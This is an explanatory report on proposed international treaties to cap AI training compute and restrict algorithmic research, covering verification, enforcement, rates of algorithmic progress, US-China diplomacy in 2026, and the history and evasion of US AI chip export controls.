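| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s together | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for retraining an existing model | Owners may keep running them |

Aguirre's training cap was above every known run when he wrote. By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra had probably almost reached it, but the cap would have stopped few if any of the models now in use. Aguirre expected the cap to become less effective as methods improved, and would let the international agency lower it. He also noted that the price of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. If that continued for ten years, the $500,000 cluster at the limit of the institute's draft would cost about $14,000, and some hobbyists' clusters would start to need inspection.

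### What people would keep and what they would lose

All three proposals would allow many specialised systems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute by Aguirre's figure, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is below the lowest threshold in the table. Scher and colleagues would also leave research on drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate models unrestricted, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

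The proposals differ most over general-purpose assistants. Under the 2023 treaty, people could have used only models weaker than GPT-4. The institute's draft would let them keep the assistants that existed when the treaty took effect, with modest updates, but developers could not use more compute to train stronger successors. Aguirre would allow stronger assistants up to his cap, though he wants developers to avoid combining great ability, broad scope and freedom to act in one system. He calls systems without that combination "Tool AI", and they are similar to the tools Karnofsky described in 2012.

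Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who said that models of GPT-4's generation could by themselves drive 20 or 30 years of economic growth. That is one economist's guess, and it doesn't cover problems that only a more capable system could solve. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would come later and calls this "a real cost". He answers that people can still build stronger systems once they know how to do so safely, whereas they could not undo a catastrophe. But later cures would not help patients who die during the delay, so his argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how long the delay would last.

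In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues list further drawbacks: the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. But they argue that the danger of abuse is also greater on the present course, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence and between one and ten people might control it.

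The treaty's promise to leave existing models alone may be hard to keep. It rests on a judgement from August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that if a model could automate that research, inspectors would have to monitor what people use it for, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether chips are training something new. Since then, AI has come to do a growing share of the research at leading developers. A treaty signed now would let people keep far more capable assistants than one signed in 2025, but inspectors would also have to supervise users more closely.

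### The Security Council and the Trump–Xi meetings

The heads of the largest AI companies have asked governments for limits, but not for a cap on the size of training runs. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke to the UN Security Council, as did Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Amodei said that badly managed AI could threaten all of humanity, and Altman said that people could lose control of the future to it. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify which models could do so, and to adopt common testing standards.

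The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain takes over the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The United States refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". A day earlier, President Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology while the country competes with China. Because the institute's draft needs the United States as a founding member with a veto, this refusal is enough to block it.

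Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later that week. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and to open a channel for handling serious incidents. The dialogue's name refers to AI in general, for which "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the new working groups.

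The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the less established outlet BigGo Finance, goes further and reports that they accepted minimum safety rules and discussed superintelligence without defining it, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export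 controls, as Ng noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

None of these reported agreements limits training runs or provides for counting chips or admitting inspectors. But they resemble the first steps of a six-stage plan that Scher and colleagues attached to their draft. In the first stage, the two countries jointly renounce certain uses of AI. In the second, they open secure lines between their officials, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential lists of data centres. Trump and Xi have not announced anything like the last two measures, and negotiations on a cap come only in the third stage.

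### Could anyone enforce it?

Scher and colleagues agree that governments do not yet have the will to sign. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The Security Council session is some evidence against their optimism, since the American government heard the warning from the companies' own leaders and still refused. A clear disaster might sway governments more than testimony, but the treaty is meant to take effect before one happens.

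Opponents can say that, even if signed, the treaty would bind only countries willing to be bound. Members could plausibly threaten a small state that hides a data centre, but a threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States is much less believable, because both have nuclear weapons. The proposal itself cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. One such failure would be worse under this treaty, since the proposal argues that a single superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone.

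In reply, Scher and colleagues point to the history of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, yet their 1991 treaty on nuclear missiles led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. AI chips also come from an unusually small number of factories. A government planning a secret project would need thousands of chips, a large supply of electricity and skilled staff, and would have to expect that one of the staff might inform on it. The draft treaty offers informers asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. None of this guarantees detection, and they acknowledge that it is hard to predict how well these measures would work.

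Inspection does less against a country that cheats openly. The draft leaves existing data centres standing, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once. A site the size of New Carlisle would pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour. It would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in six weeks, and other countries would have only that long to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. If members scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the services that run on those chips. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and a readiness to act. They mention but leave out of the draft a middle option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

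They judged in 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that delay would weaken it. For example, if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after two years a developer could match DeepSeek-V3, their reference model, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what the draft allows. The head of the technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from both the United States and China.

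## A ban on research into better algorithms

A cap set in FLOP stays where it is, but developers can train better models under it as methods improve. Suppose that improvements divide the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year. After t years, a training run at the cap C is worth:

**effective compute at the cap = C × gᵗ**

If a model needed R times the cap at the start, a developer can legally train its equal once gᵗ reaches R, which takes:

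**years = log R ÷ log g**

The draft treaty's oversight of training begins at 10²² FLOP and its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. At g = 3, this hundredfold gap closes in about 4.2 years. A developer could then, without telling anyone, match the strongest new model that the treaty allowed at the start. To prevent this, the coalition would have to divide its limits by three every year. Over the same period, the limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites would shrink to a sixth of a chip, which is roughly as fast as a high-end gaming card. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model (*The Closing Window*, 2026).

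A cap on compute slows progress even as better algorithms weaken it, because it removes the other sources of growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, by multiplying factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. A developer who has reached the cap gains nothing more from cheaper hardware or higher spending. Better algorithms alone would take about 2.2 years to produce the growth that all three now produce in one.

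### How fast methods improve

The usual figure of 3 a year comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 a year.

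Those figures leave out reinforcement learning, which has contributed a good deal since 2023. Ho has since raised his guess to a factor of 10 a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he adds that his answer might change from day to day. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods.

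Aaron Scher, another co-author of the draft treaty, gets still higher figures in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. He used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach each of several scores on a capability index fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and his weighted average was almost 60. But the factor was about 2 for one score and 30,000 for another, which a reader took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher's overall guess is a factor of 20 a year.

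| Estimate | g per year (range) | Hundredfold gap closes in | 500-fold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pretraining only | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 4.7 years (2.5 to 7.9) | 6.3 years |
| Ho, 2026, all training | 10 (2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) | 2.7 years |
| Scher, 2025, catching up | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) | 2.1 years |

The last column shows when a developer at the draft's cap could match Grok 4, which took 500 times as much compute as the cap allows.

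Scher measured how fast developers catch up with abilities that a larger model already has. Catching up is easier than going first, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output. Scher's rate is the relevant one for a cap meant to keep developers from matching existing models. For a cap meant to prevent abilities that no model has yet, the rate of progress at the frontier matters more, but it is harder to define and measure.

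In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the price of running a finished model, whereas g describes the compute needed to train one. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or when rivals accept lower profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year from all causes, but attributes only about threefold to algorithms, after comparing open-weight models to remove the effect of competition and then allowing for cheaper hardware.

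### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formula assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that it often does not. The 2024 analysis implied that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of these gains, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times as efficient. Published estimates for other improvements added a further factor of less than ten.

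They then trained models of several sizes with two designs, the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the LSTM, which was common before it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 value on the long-run trend for notable models, though the largest runs that year were far bigger. At that scale, the gains they could account for came to 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year, a rate that would close a hundredfold gap in 6.2 years. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data explained 88% of those gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be 20-fold, or a factor of about 1.3 a year.

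Gundlach and colleagues concluded that limits on compute may substantially slow progress in algorithms too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough compute to exploit them. Under a fixed cap, ability would rise for a while and then level off. But the same paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to do such runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods suited to small ones.

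The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models requires extrapolating across several orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. The conference listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold, twice the figure in the revised paper. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for a change over time in how much extra compute helps and found no statistically significant one, although all the estimates pointed in the expected direction.

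The draft treaty's cap is almost 80 times the compute budget at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain. Even if they are right, developers working at the cap would keep a gain at least that large. They would lose only the extra benefit that old and new methods bring in still larger runs.

Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a millionfold gain between them, yet their algorithms do not look that different. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models. A ban only on new algorithms would not cover this work on data.

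### How much compute past advances needed

Since researchers need compute to test ideas, a strict enough cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress without any ban on research. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using 36 pretraining advances from two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each advance, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments, where the paper gave enough detail, and noted the speed of the hardware. The table gives three examples, with hardware converted to H100s.

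| Advance | What it does | Compute for the experiments | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | less than a tenth of an H100 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the same calculation with less traffic to memory | 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 H100s |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the data needed for training among many chips | negligible | 50 H100s |

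One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat the Transformer experiments in little more than a day. A quarter of the advances on the list used negligible compute, typically because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Their inventors could show that the result was unchanged without training a whole model, though some needed many chips at once.

Barnett then asked which advances would have been possible under various hypothetical caps. About half would have been possible under a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. The draft treaty lets anyone own twice that many chips without monitoring, so its hardware limit would probably have stopped fewer advances. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

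The count understates the compute used for each advance because it leaves out failed experiments and the later, larger tests that showed an idea still worked at scale. But it also overstates the compute needed, because researchers with less of it would have used it more carefully. The list excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and covers only pretraining.

The compute used to develop new algorithmic advances has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding advances that needed almost none. If the trends continue to 2028, the median advance will require about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit of 16 chips would then obstruct far more research than it would have in the past.

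Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a group at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. This can still be compatible with Barnett's count. The Transformer's inventors, for example, needed very little compute, but most of its advantage appears in large training runs. Under a strict cap, researchers might therefore be able to invent such a method but not see its full advantage.

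### Distillation, longer inference and scattered chips

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities after training with 3% of the teacher's compute. The draft treaty covers this by counting the teacher's training too, but to enforce that rule an inspector would have to know where the training text came from, and developers often do not say whether they distilled a model. Distillation can spread existing abilities but helps less in surpassing the best available teacher, so a cap that stopped the largest training runs would also limit what others could copy.

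Letting a model work longer on each question can raise its ability without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, training models to reason at length before answering improved results on some benchmarks by as much as the Transformer had. The draft places no limit on how long an existing model may work on a question. Barnett notes that very long inference may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. Such monitoring helps less with models that run on home hardware. At the end of 2025, the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

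A training run can also be spread over many sites. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s, each legal on its own, could together reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks at 50% utilisation. Slow connections between the sites would lengthen this, but large companies and small groups are publishing ways to train with less communication. The draft already counts chips working on one task as a single group, so the difficulty is detecting them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade such a search.

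Barnett thinks a government that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. He argues for acting before advances occur, because a published method is almost impossible to withdraw.

### Five kinds of restricted research

The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies Yudkowsky's 2025 book, lists five categories of restricted research. The table shows how each could weaken a cap and what benefit people might lose without it.

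| Restricted research | How it could weaken the cap | What people might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods for making frontier models, or for developing, deploying or using AI more efficiently | The same ability takes less compute | Cheaper assistants that use less energy |
| Training spread over many sites or suited to consumer hardware | Developers can hide large runs | Training by groups without a large data centre |
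| Approaches to AI other than machine learning | A new approach might need little compute | Perhaps systems that are easier to understand |
| Better manufacturing of AI chips and their parts | Factories can produce more compute | Cheaper chips for science and industry |
| Faster or more efficient AI chip designs | Each permitted chip does more | Lower electricity use |

Under the article, a research division of the treaty's international agency would classify each of these activities as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Governments would have to prevent banned research within their borders and could not help it elsewhere by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

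The division could move the line between the two classes and revise the categories as conditions change. This flexibility is useful because nobody can list in advance every discovery that might undermine a cap, but it also means that a researcher cannot tell from the treaty alone which work is forbidden. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but the first category is broad enough to cover a technique that only reduces a chatbot's electricity bill.

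The ban may also cover work that makes models safer. Gundlach and colleagues mention instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, as a method that makes models more useful without making pretraining more efficient. Instruction tuning also makes models easier to direct. The division would often have to rule on research that makes models both more useful and easier to control.

### Finding forbidden research

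An experiment on a few chips looks like any other computing, so Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, informers and interviews with researchers to detect banned research. The draft's list of approved methods would make it hard to use a secret discovery in a large declared run, but not in a small one that nobody inspects.

The number of people to watch depends on who counts as a researcher. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimated that the top AI companies employ 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, though the written draft puts the figure at about 5,000. His estimate rose to perhaps 100,000 when he included chip companies and others with relevant skills, and the world has tens of millions of software engineers. The smallest group is manageable, and a government could hardly recruit many of its members for a secret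 project without someone noticing. But Barnett's examples suggest that useful discoveries can come from people with modest equipment, who could be anywhere in the larger groups.

Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He described a case in which the United States and China each secretly set aside some chips and a few leading scientists before inspections begin. A country with no secret programme would have trouble proving it, since it might still refuse to open its classified laboratories. Interviews would also do little to stop research that AI systems carry out themselves.

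Even with these problems, the ban could still be useful. Researchers now build on one another's published work, and a ban on publishing, teaching and funding would slow that exchange even if some people continued in secret. A lower g would make the cap last longer. If the ban reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold gap would take more than 11 years to close. But nobody has measured how much such a ban would reduce g, so a government relying on the cap would have to guess.

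### Nuclear secrets and free inquiry

A ban on publishing and teaching goes further than most limits on dangerous technology, which apply to materials or machines. Scher's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

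The courts have never settled whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the higher courts did not rule. Scher acknowledges that the constitutional position is unclear but still calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid work on biological weapons and stop researchers from sharing some results with foreigners.

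The nuclear precedent shows that a democracy can restrict research for decades, but it is weaker evidence on whether secrecy would work for AI. A country that learned how to design a bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track. Someone who learned a forbidden training method would need only chips, and the draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100s. Nuclear secrets also began inside government laboratories, whereas AI researchers work mostly for private companies and have published much of what they know. Scher himself points out that AI's uses and dangers are harder to separate than those of nuclear technology.

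### What better methods are worth

The algorithmic progress that weakens a cap also makes AI more affordable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* credits better algorithms with cutting the price of answering graduate-level science questions with open-weight models by a factor of 3.2 a year. If that continued for four years, a task that now costs a dollar would cost about a cent. A successful ban would prevent most of this saving. Cheaper hardware lowers prices by a further factor of 1.3 a year, but it could not make up the difference for long because the draft also restricts research into better chips.

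The ban would most hurt those who cannot afford much AI at present prices, such as schools and clinics in poor countries. Companies that can already pay for the best models would lose less if prices stopped falling, but they would also have to go without stronger models.

Barnett accepts that limiting algorithmic research would delay benefits as well as risks, but thinks a safer and more stable path is probably worth the delay. A narrower ban might preserve more of the benefits by allowing methods that make existing models cheaper to run but not those that make new models cheaper to train. These methods are hard to separate because developers also run models as part of training, both to write training data and to let models practise during reinforcement learning, so making models cheaper to run also makes training cheaper.

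### The request to pause cryptography research

The US government may already have tried a much narrower research pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had been discussing it privately since the summer with officials, including some at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results.

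On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports of a pause request and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Three days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some current encryption. They said there was no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

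Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued that people learn to strengthen a code by trying to break it. She favoured careful disclosure, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Her case is strong for encryption, because people can replace a code once they know it is weak. The NSA has already urged organisations to move to the newer standards. But publishing a cheaper way to train a dangerous model would help attackers without giving defenders an obvious fix. That makes secrecy easier to justify under the treaty than in cryptography.

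If VandeHei's account is right, it also shows that a government can discuss sensitive research with a few large companies for months without a leak. But those companies came forward themselves and had the compute that an attack would need. The treaty would have to reach people who do small-scale, undeclared work, and it would have to reach all of them because rival teams often make the same discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses independently, so a pause by either company would not have stopped the other.

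## United States export controls on AI chips

The draft treaties have not taken effect, and the largest hardware limit that a government has put into practice is narrower. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused to grant one. American developers face no such limit, so the controls could never have halted AI progress and could at most give those developers a lead.

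### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, had to define a fast chip. It multiplied a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

**performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the score stays the same, so a seller can't lower it by choosing a different number length.

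The 2022 rule covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links, which ended sales of both chips. It also began counting density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not get around the limit by using many small chips. Nvidia then made the H20, which scores 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400 in the new rule.

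| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Blocked October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Made for China, blocked October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Blocked October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Made for China, blocked October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Made for China, blocked April 2025, reopened that summer |
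| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Blocked at launch, case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Blocked at launch |

The rule left China with the H20, a chip that was poor for training but slightly better than the banned H100 at inference for a single user. A developer needs almost seven H20s to match one H100 in training. When a model answers a single user, however, the chips spend most of their time reading its weights from memory, and the H20 has faster memory. Two H20s can read the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3-70B about 57 times a second, against 48 times for two H100s, and each reading produces one token of the answer.

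### Four years of changing policy

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen allies would have been able to buy chips freely, while most other countries would each have had a quota equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, just before companies would have had to comply.

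The Trump administration was also undecided about China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia announced a charge of $5.5 billion. By August it had agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump approved sales of the much faster H200, with 25% going to the government. The H200's total processing performance is more than three times the 2022 limit. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned that decision into a policy of considering licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. For each product, the total computing power a seller ships to China may be at most half of what it sells to American customers.

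At the end of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for controlled chips even if it is outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed.

Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting chips abroad, for example by using a Malaysian data centre over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule against this. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences for Indonesia,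 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain these licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes a plan to tighten the controls by attaching three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, taking the decision away from the president. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diverted chips. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair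 and the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, approved it on 3 December. Six days later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that criticism of Nvidia's compliance with the existing law had moved lawmakers to back the package.

### How much computing China has

In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power it could identify was in the United States and 15% was in China. The survey captured only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the shares are rough. Epoch AI also counted chips by location rather than by user, so a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it.

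Estimates of smuggling vary even more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Scher and colleagues estimated a total of between 100,000 and one million H100s for all years up to 2025. On either estimate, smuggled chips could be a small or a large part of China's supply.

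The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, enough to buy nearly 400,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, or more than half the capacity of New Carlisle. Some of the chips may have gone to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia and perhaps onward, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry.

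Apart from problems of detection, the case also showed that a government that uses chips in trade talks has a reason to enforce its own limits on them loosely. The treasury secretary said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

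China's factories could not make up the shortage quickly. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, is rated at about four-fifths of an H100's speed, so that output would equal at most 160,000 H100s, less than a quarter of New Carlisle's computing capacity. Kessler was defending his own agency's controls, and Huawei has since planned large increases. But Huawei's suppliers cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, which has probably held back Chinese chipmaking more than any rule about finished chips.

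### How many months Chinese models trail

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose owners keep the weights secret. This is a reasonable way to compare China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but it leaves out China's closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open-weight model's score on the day its weights were released and found when a closed model had first reached that score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

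| Source | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on its capability index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
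| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI equates its four-month gap with the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Another Epoch AI estimate puts the gap at three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) got its figure by fitting data on the length of tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they take a person. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that China's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models.

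*How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag is about twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, as on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on very similar material, in which case the public tests understate the lag. Every figure also leaves out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

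Chips alone are unlikely to explain the gap. In his data, Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost three months further back than Kimi, even though Amazon faces no export controls. Besides chips, a company needs skilled staff and a reason to put its best work into a model it gives away.

### What the controls caused

A country can have far fewer chips than the leader and still trail by only months. The formula for how long a cap lasts also gives this lag. If two countries use equally good methods, one with 1/R of the leader's compute trails by log R ÷ log G years, where G is the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year.

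Epoch AI's shares give R = 5, and *From AGI to ASI* estimates G at 11 a year, so the lag would be about eight months. Even a tenfold shortage would produce a lag of less than a year, and a shortage of only 2.2-fold would be enough to produce a lag of four months.

So the controls could have restricted hardware severely and still left Chinese models only months behind. The observed lag is mostly shorter than eight months, possibly because Chinese developers can train on the output of American models, read published research and rent chips abroad. They may also get more out of each chip, or have more chips than the survey found.

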